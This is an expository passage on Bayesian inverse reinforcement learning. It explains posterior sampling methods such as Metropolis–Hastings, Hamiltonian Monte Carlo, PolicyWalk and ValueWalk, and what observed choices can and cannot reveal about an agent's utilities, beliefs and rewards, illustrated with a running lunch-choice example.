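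The learner can find more explanations for an action when it considers the action's later consequences. Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, where its preferred action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour. They argue that a single best guess is misleading here, and that the learner should keep a probability for each explanation.

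Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot uncertain about the reward function loses the least value on average by acting as though the posterior mean were the true reward function. For any fixed policy, the total value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over all the candidate reward functions equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the highest average value. This result covers only expected losses, so a robot that must avoid rare disasters needs the rest of the posterior as well.

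The difficult part is the computation. To find the likelihood of a single candidate reward function, the learner has to solve a whole planning problem and obtain $Q^*$. Going in the other direction is much easier, since rearranging the equation for $Q^*$ gives the reward in one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Bajgar and colleagues therefore infer the long-run values and calculate the rewards from them. They approximate the posterior with normal distributions. Their method is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw screen images, which came from two Atari games.

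## Sampling the posterior

### Why listing every possibility fails

The candy example had three features with two possible utilities each, so there were eight cases to check. Each extra feature doubles that number, so 20 features give 1,048,576 cases and 30 give more than a billion. Two utility levels per feature is also very coarse. With ten levels each, 20 features would give $10^{20}$ cases.

Posterior sampling avoids the need to list every possible set of utilities. The learner draws many sets at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. If cookies have a positive utility in 840 of 1,000 samples, the learner estimates a probability of about 0.84 that Alice likes cookies. A thousand independent samples make this estimate equally accurate with three features or 300, but samples become harder to obtain as features are added.

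### Weighting draws from the prior

The simplest method draws sets of utilities from the prior and weights each by how well it predicts the observed choices. If $u^{(i)}$ is the $i$th draw, the expected utility of candy X is approximately

$$E(u_X \mid D) \approx \frac{\sum_i u_X^{(i)}\, P(D \mid u^{(i)})}{\sum_i P(D \mid u^{(i)})}.$$

Jern and colleagues drew 20 million sets of utilities for five candies this way. Their hardest case was a person choosing a single candy, X, over a bag of four others, a choice with an average probability of 1 in 1,556 under their prior. The weights of the 20 million draws therefore add up to about 12,900. No weight can exceed one, so the draws are equivalent to at least that many independent samples from the posterior, which is plenty.

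The method becomes impractical when there are many features and the choices are informative. Suppose the choices narrow each utility to a tenth of its prior range. With five features, about one draw in 100,000 falls within all the narrowed ranges, so 20 million draws yield about 200 useful ones. With ten features, the fraction is one in 10 billion, and the same 20 million draws will probably yield none.

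### Metropolis–Hastings, with one step by hand

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm starts each draw from the previous one. It proposes a small random change to the current set of utilities and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the two sets' posterior probabilities. The denominator of Bayes's rule is the same for both, so it cancels and the learner never has to compute it.

Suppose the deli offers Alice only a box with eggplant and a cookie, and going without lunch has a utility of 0. She takes the box on four days out of five. Let $\alpha = 1$, and give each feature's utility a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The current utilities are 0.5 for both features, and the random change produces 1.2 for eggplant and 0.8 for the cookie.

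| | Current | Proposed | Proposed ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the box | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Probability $p$ of taking it on one day | 0.731 | 0.881 | |
| Likelihood, $p^4(1-p)$ | 0.0768 | 0.0717 | 0.934 |
| Prior density, relative to its peak | 0.779 | 0.353 | 0.454 |
| Likelihood × prior | 0.0598 | 0.0254 | 0.424 |

The algorithm always accepts a proposal with a ratio above 1. Here it accepts with probability 0.424, so it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves to the proposed utilities if the number is below 0.424. If it rejects the proposal, it records the current utilities again.

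The algorithm would always accept the reverse move, from (1.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5). If it proposes the two moves equally often, it ends up spending 0.424 times as long near (1.2, 0.8) as near (0.5, 0.5), which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The sequence of recorded utilities is called a chain. The learner usually discards the early part because it depends on where the chain started.

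Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm rejects most large random changes, while small ones produce nearly identical samples.

### Following the slope

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes better proposals by using the slope of the posterior. For the logit rule and independent normal priors with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope for feature $k$ is

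$$\frac{\partial \log p(u \mid D)}{\partial u_k} = \alpha \sum_n \Big( x_{c_n k} - \sum_{j \in M_n} P(j \mid M_n, u)\, x_{jk} \Big) - \frac{u_k - m}{\sigma^2}.$$

The sum compares how often the agent chose feature $k$ with how often it would be expected to under the current utilities. At (0.5, 0.5), Alice would be expected to take the box 5 × 0.731 = 3.66 times. She took it four times, which contributes +0.34, and the prior contributes −0.5. The slope is therefore −0.16 for both utilities, so slightly lower values would be more probable.

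Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current utilities as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push, uses the surface's slope to calculate the ball's path in small steps, and proposes a point on that path. This point can be far from the start and still have high posterior density. An acceptance test corrects for the error from calculating the path in steps.

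Stan, a widely used statistics program, runs a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which stops the path when it starts to double back. A researcher writes down the prior and the likelihood, and Stan calculates the slopes. Helzner, who fitted choice models in Stan, warns that a rule that scores each option by its worst case could not simply be swapped in, because a minimum has kinks where the slope jumps. The formula for complements such as wheels and frames has the same problem.

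### When every sample requires a plan

For single choices, computing each likelihood takes only a few sums. For sequences of actions, the learner needs the long-run values $Q^*$ for every reward function it proposes. Value iteration is one way to compute them. It starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the equation for $Q^*$. Each pass takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

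Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a grid of 100 squares with four actions and make 100 passes to compute each likelihood. Without shortcuts, evaluating one candidate takes about 4 million operations. Each pass multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, so at most 0.6% of the original error remains with their $\gamma$ of 0.95, but up to 37% would remain with $\gamma = 0.99$. Larger problems quickly become infeasible. A situation described by six quantities, each divided into ten levels, has a million states, and a single pass then takes about 4 trillion operations.

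Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation required with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It places a grid over the space of reward functions and moves between neighbouring points, keeping track of the best policy for the current point. A small change in the rewards often leaves that policy optimal, and for a fixed policy the long-run values are a linear function of the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. The algorithm then checks whether any action is now better than the policy's choice. If so, it updates the policy, usually in only a few steps. It then applies the acceptance test as before.

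Ramachandran and Amir also prove that with a uniform prior, the chain gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as states are added. This keeps the highest and lowest values of the posterior within a fixed factor of each other, so the chain never has to cross a region of very low relative probability. They argue that the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy. However, with $\alpha$ fixed, larger rewards also make the agent more decisive, so the guarantee doesn't cover demonstrations that strongly favour some reward functions over others.

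Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 method, ValueWalk, avoids planning altogether by sampling long-run values and working back to the rewards. This also makes the slopes easy to find, so the method can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They compared it with PolicyWalk on three small grids, measuring the seconds needed for each effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent sample:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
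|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, so ValueWalk was faster without being less accurate. On harder tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours.

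QVIRL, the 2026 method that fits normal distributions to the long-run values, saves time by replacing sampling with optimisation. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on 100 random grids, where its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. AVRIL, an older method, is fast because it keeps only a single best guess of the long-run values, which ignores much of the uncertainty a Bayesian method is supposed to measure. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 52% of the time.

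Katupilla and Lakshminath split the sampling between processors, using a model that groups agents by their tastes and infers what each group wants. Eight processors made the sampling 4.79 times as fast, but the score for grouping agents correctly fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They attribute the drop to the step that merges the processors' results and propose a central update to fix it.

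Economists have a shortcut that doesn't use sampling. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces it to Hotz and Miller, who showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine differences in long-run value. If Alice walks to the deli 85% of the time instead of eating at her desk, and $\alpha = 1$, the walk must be worth $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.7, more to her. Researchers can estimate such probabilities directly from behaviour, so they don't have to solve the planning problem repeatedly. The 2025 paper also shows that the logarithm of the choice probabilities can replace the reward when comparing the values of policies, without identifying the reward. This approach needs enough data to estimate the probabilities well, including in situations the agent rarely visits.

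A neural network can also learn in advance to solve the agent's decision problem. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) trained one for ten minutes to predict the best action for any combination of the agent's costs and beliefs. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples given 60 observed actions then took ten seconds. Their tasks involve single movements, such as throwing a ball at a target, so the method doesn't yet cover plans.

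For now, very large applications do not compute a posterior. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps estimated route preferences from 110 million trips. The result was a single estimate of a reward function with 360 million parameters.

### What to do with the samples

Suppose a learner has four posterior samples of how much Alice values a cookie and a slice of cake. A real run would have thousands, but the calculations are the same.

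| Sample | Cookie | Cake | Probability she takes the cookie ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.604 |

To predict her next choice, the learner averages the last column and gets 0.60 for the cookie. Averaging the utilities first and then applying the logit rule would give 0.44, which wrongly makes cake the more likely choice. To estimate the probability that she prefers cookies, the learner counts the samples in which the cookie has a higher utility than the cake, which is three out of four, or 75%.

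But a helper picking a dessert for Alice should bring the cake, which has the higher expected utility. Alice knows whether she hates cookies and would avoid one if she did. The helper doesn't know, and would miss the risk by making a single best guess from any of the first three samples.

Helpers can also use the samples to act more cautiously. On the random grids, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the average value across the posterior with policies that maximise the average over the worst 10% of cases. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward. With samples from ValueWalk, caution raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average from 112.1 to 107.7. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, caution raised the worst-case score by only 0.7 and lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6, so an approximation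 can be good enough for averages but still describe rare disasters poorly.

### How poor identification looks in the output

Suppose Alice then faces the same choice a thousand times and takes the box 800 times. Her choices now fix the combined utility of eggplant and cookie at about 1.39, but give no information about how it is split between the two. If we plot the samples with eggplant on one axis and cookie on the other, they form a long, thin ridge, because whenever one utility is higher, the other is lower by almost the same amount. Their correlation is −0.99. The section on proofs derives such ridges from the choice rule.

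The posterior can also have a ridge when the agent's choices are steps in a plan. In one of the ValueWalk tests, an agent heads for a square that ends the episode and gives a reward of 10. Some posterior samples give this square a negative reward, but only when the other squares also have negative rewards. The agent may be heading for the exit because it likes that square or because it wants to get away from the others.

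A ridge in the posterior slows down Metropolis–Hastings because the jumps have to be small enough to stay on it. Alice's ridge is about 18 times as long as it is wide, so a chain that moves randomly back and forth needs about 18², or more than 300, jumps to get from one end to the other. Researchers call this slow mixing. Mixing speed doesn't show whether the utilities are identified, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can travel along the same ridge much faster, and a chain may also mix slowly because its jumps are the wrong size.

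A common convergence check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. The resulting ratio, $\hat{R}$, should be close to 1. A value near 1 suggests that the chains have converged to the same posterior, but that posterior may still contain almost no information about the agent.

The most direct sign of non-identifiability is a posterior as wide as the prior, but it is easy to miss if the learner looks at one utility at a time. After a thousand lunches, the standard deviation of the cookie's utility has fallen from 1 to 0.71, but the standard deviation of the difference between the cookie's utility and the eggplant's is still 1.41, the same as before Alice chose anything. Helzner found a milder version in simulations of choices between uncertain prospects, where the posterior for beliefs and utilities barely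 narrowed even though the agent's sensitivity was estimated well and the standard calibration checks showed no problem.

The learner can also change the prior and run the analysis again:

| Prior (mean, standard deviation) | Cookie's utility after 1,000 lunches | Probability that Alice likes cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Both features (0, 1) | 0.69 ± 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Cookie (1, 1), eggplant (0, 1) | 1.19 ± 0.71 | 0.95 |
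| Both features (0, 5) | 0.69 ± 3.54 | 0.58 |

If the utility were well identified, a thousand choices would make these rows nearly the same. The rows differ, but the combined utility of the box is about 1.39 in all three.

This test works only if the chains have run long enough. Katupilla and Lakshminath tried several priors on the number of kinds of agent, when the true number was two. After 300 rounds of sampling, three of the priors gave the same wrong answer, three kinds, because their chains had got stuck in the same place. A run of 500 rounds found the right number.

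### Why a tidy posterior proves little

A prior is proper if its probabilities add up to one. With a proper prior, the posterior for a set of choices is proper too, as long as the choices were possible. The likelihood is a probability, so its average over the prior is at most one. That average is the denominator of Bayes's rule, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution. This holds even if the choices were uninformative. Along Alice's ridge the likelihood is flat, so the bell curve for the cookie gets its shape from the prior.

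An improper prior makes the problem more visible. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that a learner who doesn't want to limit the size of rewards could give every reward function equal weight. On an endless ridge, the denominator in Bayes' rule is infinite, so there is no posterior to sample. A chain would drift ever farther along the ridge, giving cookies an enormous utility and eggplant an enormous negative one. A researcher would notice that something was wrong, whereas a proper prior would have produced a plausible number.

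In 13 of Jern and colleagues' 47 choices, the person had only one option or every bag contained candy X, so the choice couldn't reveal how much they liked X. The method still returned an expected utility for X of 4.00, the mean of the prior. When the items were electric shocks and the prior mean was −4, it returned −4.00 for the same 13 choices.

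## Proofs about what choices reveal when the choice rule is known

A learner who knows the choice rule can work out, before seeing any choices, which parts of the posterior will come from the data and which from the prior. To do this, the learner looks for changes to the utilities that leave every choice probability the same. This section assumes the learner has the right rule, since a wrong or unknown one causes further problems.

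### Zero and scale

If we divide the logit probabilities of two options, the denominator cancels:

$$\ln \frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \alpha\,(U_i - U_j).$$

Utilities affect choices only through their differences, multiplied by the sensitivity $\alpha$. Adding 10 to the utility of every box therefore doesn't change the choice probabilities, and neither does doubling every utility while halving $\alpha$.

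If Alice has to take one of three lunch boxes, her choices can't show whether she likes any of them or is picking the least bad, because they don't fix a zero point for her utilities. If she can also go without lunch, her choices show how each box compares with having no lunch. Setting the utility of no lunch to zero is a convention, so a positive utility shows only that she prefers the box to going hungry.

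The utilities of features can have more than one zero point that choices don't determine. Every box on Alice's original menu holds one sandwich and one dessert, so adding 5 to the utility of each sandwich and subtracting 5 from that of each dessert leaves every box's total utility unchanged. If the deli keeps to this pattern and Alice always takes a box, her choices can determine at most four independent combinations of the six utilities, such as eggplant's utility minus turkey's.

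The amount that can be added to every option's utility without changing the agent's choices can also vary between situations. Ortega (2026) shows this in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* for agents that start from default habits and adjust them. For example, if every lunch were worth 5 more to Alice on cold days than on warm days, she would still choose among them in exactly the same way.

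The missing scale matters less for predicting one person's behaviour. A learner can set $\alpha = 1$, which defines a unit of utility as the gap between two options at which the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who assumes the wrong sensitivity but is right about everything else infers a positive multiple of the true reward function, so the ranking of possible policies stays the same.

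Choice frequencies alone don't show which of two people has the stronger preference. Suppose Alice picks cookies over cake 88% of the time and Bob does so 73% of the time. If $\alpha = 1$ for both, Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. But Bob might care just as much and choose half as attentively, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Someone with a single cookie to give away can't tell from these choices who would enjoy it more.

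### Choices without errors

An agent who always takes the best option reveals even less. If three sandwiches are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the agent, it makes the same choices as it would if they were worth 300, 2 and 1. Any utilities that rank the options in the same order fit the choices equally well, so the choices show what the agent prefers but not how strongly.

Unlimited data does not remove this problem. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which a learner divides the true utilities by a number $k$ and adds a constant to keep their overall size the same. The result fits all of the agent's choices for every $k$, but as $k$ grows, the utilities approach the same value for every option, which describes an agent with no preferences. A learner who increased $k$ as the data accumulated would explain every choice and still converge on the wrong utilities.

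If a meal's utility is the sum of the utilities of its sandwich and dessert, choices provide some information about the strength of preferences. Suppose Alice prefers turkey to eggplant when the desserts are the same, and a cookie to cake when the sandwiches are the same. If she takes eggplant with a cookie over turkey with cake, the utility gap between cookie and cake must be larger than the gap between turkey and eggplant. More menus of this kind would narrow the possibilities further, but each one provides only an inequality.

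The learner can infer the strength of a preference from how often the agent errs because it knows how the noise is distributed. Under the logit rule with $\alpha = 1$, an agent who takes the better option 73% of the time has a utility gap of 1 between the options, and one who takes it 88% of the time has a gap of 2. Under probit, where the noise is normally distributed, the gap at 88% is 1.9 times the gap at 73%, close to the logit ratio of 2. But the gap at 99.3% is 5 times the gap at 73% under logit and only 4 times under probit. Estimates of very strong preferences therefore depend heavily on which rule the learner assumes.

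### Many features, few menus

A menu of $n$ options gives the learner at most $n - 1$ independent comparisons, because once we know how every other option compares with the first, the remaining comparisons follow. Each comparison concerns one combination of feature utilities, or one direction in the space of utilities:

$$U_j - U_1 = \sum_k u_k\,(x_{jk} - x_{1k}).$$

Choices from $T$ menus of $n$ options can depend on at most $T(n-1)$ directions. With five menus of three options, that is at most 10 directions, so if there are 20 features, at least 10 directions have no effect on the choices. Showing the agent the same five menus a thousand times would let us estimate the first 10 more precisely but would not add any others.

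We can work out exactly what happens to the rest of the posterior under the usual prior. Split the utilities into two parts, $u = u_{\text{seen}} + u_{\text{unseen}}$, where $u_{\text{seen}}$ lies in the directions that the menus compare and $u_{\text{unseen}}$ is at right angles to all of them. An independent normal prior with equal variances looks the same from every angle, so it splits into separate factors for the two parts. The likelihood depends only on $u_{\text{seen}}$, which gives

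$$p(u \mid D) \propto \big[P(D \mid u_{\text{seen}})\, p(u_{\text{seen}})\big] \times p(u_{\text{unseen}}).$$

The posterior for $u_{\text{unseen}}$ equals the prior. In the example, each of the 20 features starts with variance $\sigma^2$, for a total of $20\sigma^2$. The unseen directions keep at least $10\sigma^2$ of this, so features keep at least half of their prior variance on average. The variance of some features may fall by much more than the average, but then the variance of others must fall by less.

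Other priors can also change the estimates in the unseen directions. If the prior assumes that people who like cookies usually like cake, evidence that Alice likes cookies will raise the estimate for cake even if cake has never been on a menu. A sparse prior can favour explanations that use only a few features. In both cases, the estimates depend on assumptions about tastes that Alice's choices haven't tested.

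Nor does the learner always need to know every utility. It can predict a choice from a new menu if the comparisons on that menu are combinations of comparisons it has already seen. Suppose Alice has chosen many times between eggplant and turkey, each with a cookie, and between a cookie and cake, each with turkey. The deli now offers eggplant with cake against turkey with a cookie. The utility difference on this menu is

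$$(u_{\text{eggplant}} - u_{\text{turkey}}) - (u_{\text{cookie}} - u_{\text{cake}}),$$

and the old menus fix both brackets. The learner can predict Alice's choice even though it doesn't know what any single item is worth to her. If the new menu instead offers turkey with a cookie against turkey with no dessert, the old choices are no help, because she has always had a dessert.

The learner needs at least 10 menus of three options or 20 menus of two to determine all 20 utilities. The menus must also differ in ways that distinguish the utilities from one another. For example, a hundred menus that pair the same sandwich with the same dessert won't separate the sandwich's utility from the dessert's.

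### Features that always come together

Suppose $k$ features only ever appear as a set, like the ingredients of a sandwich that the deli won't alter. Their total utility is $S = u_1 + \dots + u_k$, and the choices depend on nothing else about them. Give each feature an independent normal prior with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of $S$ is then $k\sigma^2$, and the covariance of any one feature with $S$ is $\sigma^2$. If the learner somehow finds out $S$ exactly, the variance that remains for each feature is

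$$\operatorname{Var}(u_i \mid S) = \sigma^2 - \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{k\sigma^2} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

| Features in the set | Share of prior variance that remains | Standard deviation, if it started at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.97 |

The first row explains why Alice's posterior still had a ridge after a thousand lunches of eggplant and a cookie, when the standard deviation for the cookie stopped falling at 0.71. The uncertainty about each item is greater in larger sets. If the learner knows that a ten-ingredient sandwich is worth exactly 5 to her, and its prior treats the ingredients alike, it will estimate 0.5 for each ingredient with a standard deviation of 0.95, even if she loves the olives and is indifferent to the other nine.

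This does no harm until the deli runs out of olives, when the prediction for the new sandwich depends almost entirely on the prior.

One varied menu can separate utilities that any number of repeats of the same menu would leave combined. If the deli offers the sandwich with and without olives, the two options differ only in the olives, so Alice's choices measure the olives' utility to her. Separating all ten ingredients takes nine comparisons beyond the total. If the deli leaves the olives out only once in 50 lunches, their utility is identifiable, but only weakly, because just 20 of a thousand lunches provide evidence about it.

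### How much each choice reveals

Fisher information measures how quickly the likelihood falls, on average, as we move away from the true utilities. For the logit rule we can find it by differentiating the slope that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses and changing the sign:

$$I(u) = \alpha^2 \sum_{n=1}^{T} \sum_{j \in M_n} P(j \mid M_n, u)\,(x_j - \bar{x}_n)(x_j - \bar{x}_n)^\top, \qquad \bar{x}_n = \sum_{j \in M_n} P(j \mid M_n, u)\, x_j.$$

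The inner sum is the covariance matrix of the chosen option's features under the choice probabilities. A feature that every option on a menu shares has no variance there, so that menu adds no information about its utility. If two features always appear together, the matrix contains no information about the difference between their utilities. With plenty of data, the posterior covariance is approximately the inverse of the sum of $I(u)$ and the inverse prior covariance. Directions with zero information are unidentifiable, and those with very little are weakly identified.

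With only two options, the information that one choice provides about the utility gap is $\alpha^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. This information falls quickly as the choice becomes more certain. The table gives the number of choices needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 when $\alpha = 1$.

| True utility gap | How often the agent takes the better option | Choices needed |
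|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |

Near-certain choices reveal little about the strength of a preference, because increasing an already large utility gap barely changes behaviour. An agent with a gap of 5 chooses the worse option about seven times in a thousand, and one with a gap of 6 does so two or three times. The learner has to estimate the gap from these rare mistakes.

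A moderate amount of noise is therefore best for measuring the strength of a preference. Suppose two boxes differ in utility by 1 and the learner knows $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0$, the agent chooses at random and the learner finds out nothing. The information per choice peaks at $\alpha \approx 2.4$, where the agent takes the better box 92% of the time. The learner then needs about 230 choices, compared with about 22,000 for the same precision at $\alpha = 10$.

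At the extreme is an agent who takes the better option every time. After $N$ such choices, the likelihood of a gap $g$ is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha g}}\right)^{N},$$

which keeps rising towards 1 as $g$ increases. Suppose Alice takes the eggplant over the tuna at 100 lunches out of 100, and $\alpha = 1$. A gap of 3 would produce a record this consistent with probability 0.008, so the gap is probably larger. But a gap of 10 would produce it with probability 0.995, and a gap of 1,000 would do no worse. The data set a rough lower limit on the gap and no upper limit, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. If the prior for the gap is normal with mean 0, the most probable gap is 3.4 with a prior standard deviation of 1, 6.0 with 5, and 7.2 with 10. With a flat prior there is no most probable value. A learner who reports that Alice prefers eggplant by 6 units is mostly reporting its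 choice of prior.

Similar reasoning applies to sequences of actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for reward functions built from known features, a standard method's squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. They weight the error by the curvature of the function the method minimises, which takes the place of Fisher information. Errors in directions with no curvature have zero weight, so the result does not guarantee that the learner recovers every part of the reward.

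### Beliefs and utilities

So far Alice has known what was in each box. Now suppose the deli offers her a sealed box that she believes contains a cookie with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty. A cookie is worth $v$ to her and going without is worth 0, so the expected utility of the sealed box is $pv$. If $\alpha = 1$ and she takes it 88% of the time, then $pv = 2$. She may think a cookie has a 50% chance and value it at 4, or think it has an 80% chance and value it at 2.5. More choices of the same kind can't show which is true.

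A gamble with known odds can separate her belief $p$ from her utility $v$. Suppose the deli offers her a cookie if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If she accepts 78% of the time, then $0.5v = 1.25$, so $v = 2.5$ and her belief about the sealed box must be $p = 0.8$. We can find $p$ without knowing the sensitivity $\alpha$, because her choices fix $\alpha p v = 2$ and $0.5\alpha v = 1.25$, and $\alpha$ cancels when we divide one by the other.

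This works only if the cookie is worth the same to her in both gambles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the general form of this condition, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. We can describe an agent by one set of probabilities for the states of the world and one set of utilities for outcomes if, among other conditions, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Umbrellas violate this assumption. If Alice accepts a bet that pays her an umbrella when it rains, she may think rain is likely, or she may just find umbrellas more useful in the rain. We couldn't find out which by offering her a coin toss for an umbrella on a dry day.

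The problem is easier when bets pay money, because we can assume that an agent prefers a bet that pays more in every state. Chambers and colleagues prove that for these bets, an experiment that recovers the preferences of an agent who maximises expected utility also recovers the agent's beliefs and utilities.

If the utilities are known, the learner can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, and could then infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances of winning.

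Uncertainty can even make preferences easier to identify. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider someone who makes yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own cost, but the doctor's decisions depend on only one number, so we can set the cost of treating a healthy patient to $c$, the cost of missing a heart attack to $1 - c$, and the cost of a correct decision to zero. If a patient is having a heart attack with probability $q$, the expected cost is $c(1-q)$ for treating the patient and $(1-c)q$ for sending the patient home. The doctor therefore does best to treat whenever $q \ge c$.

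Suppose a doctor treats patients with a 10% risk but not those with an 8% risk. Then $c$ is between 0.08 and 0.10, so the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 9 to 11.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The learner can measure the strength of this preference even though the doctor makes no errors, because the odds set the scale, as noise did before.

If the tests were perfect, every patient would have a risk of either 0 or 1, and every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones would act the same way, whatever the value of $c$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that $c$ cannot be identified in this case. When there is uncertainty, the number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ is the density of cases with risks near $c$. Borderline cases are the useful ones for estimating $c$, so a learner needs ten times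 as many decisions if they are a tenth as common.

The result assumes that both the learner and the doctor know each patient's risk. A doctor who overestimates risk might treat patients whose risk is 5%, believing it is 10%. The learner would then infer that a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the doctor thinks it is 9 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell also show that uncertain decisions can reveal $c$ for some decision makers who don't follow the best rule, such as those who ignore part of the evidence.

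### Moving reward from one step to another

Sequences of actions add an ambiguity that single choices don't have. Alice is again at her desk, where a snack is worth 1. If she walks to the deli, she can order lunch, worth 3, or coffee, worth 1. After a snack, lunch or coffee, she goes back to work and nothing more happens, so the three states are the desk, the deli and work. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking is worth 2.7 to her, as before.

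Now choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward function to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

This is called potential shaping. It works like a loan, since the agent receives $\Phi$ on the way into a state and pays it back on the way out. If we subtract $\Phi(s)$ from the old long-run values, they satisfy the equation for the new ones:

$$R'(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\Big] = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

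Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the differences between them are unchanged and the logit probabilities are too. Setting $\Phi$ to 3 or 10 at the deli, and to 0 elsewhere, gives two more reward functions for Alice:

| Explanation | Snack | Walk | Lunch | Coffee | Probability she walks | Probability she walks if the deli is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes lunch | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
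| She likes the walk | 1 | 2.7 | 0 | −2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| She loves the walk and hates lunch | 1 | 9 | −7 | −9 | 0.85 | 0.9997 |

In all three cases, the walk followed by lunch is worth 2.7, and once at the deli she orders lunch over coffee 88% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the cases using any record of ordinary lunchtimes.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that this count is exact for the kind of agent economists model, which takes its own later noise into account. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any assignment of long-run values to the states, exactly one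 reward function produces both.

One such assignment gives every state a long-run value of zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes an agent who gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this assumption.

Rewards can also depend on where an action leads, which gives another way for different rewards to produce the same choices. Suppose the walk ends at an open deli half the time and at a closed one half the time. A reward of 2 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed has the same average as a reward of 1 for the walk itself, and the agent's plans depend only on the average. Redistributing reward among an action's outcomes therefore doesn't change the agent's choices, as long as the average stays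 the same. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can take any value.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give a logit agent the same policy exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. They prove the same for the economists' kind of agent. If the agent always acts optimally, its choices reveal much less about its rewards. For example, the learner could explain everything the agent did by giving the best action in every state the same positive reward, of any size, and every other action zero.

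### Taking the answer to a new environment

Skalse and Abate prove that, in the environment where the learner watched a logit agent, all the reward functions that fit the agent's policy rank every possible policy in the same order. The ambiguity therefore does no harm in that environment, and a robot could use any row of the table to plan Alice's ordinary lunchtimes.

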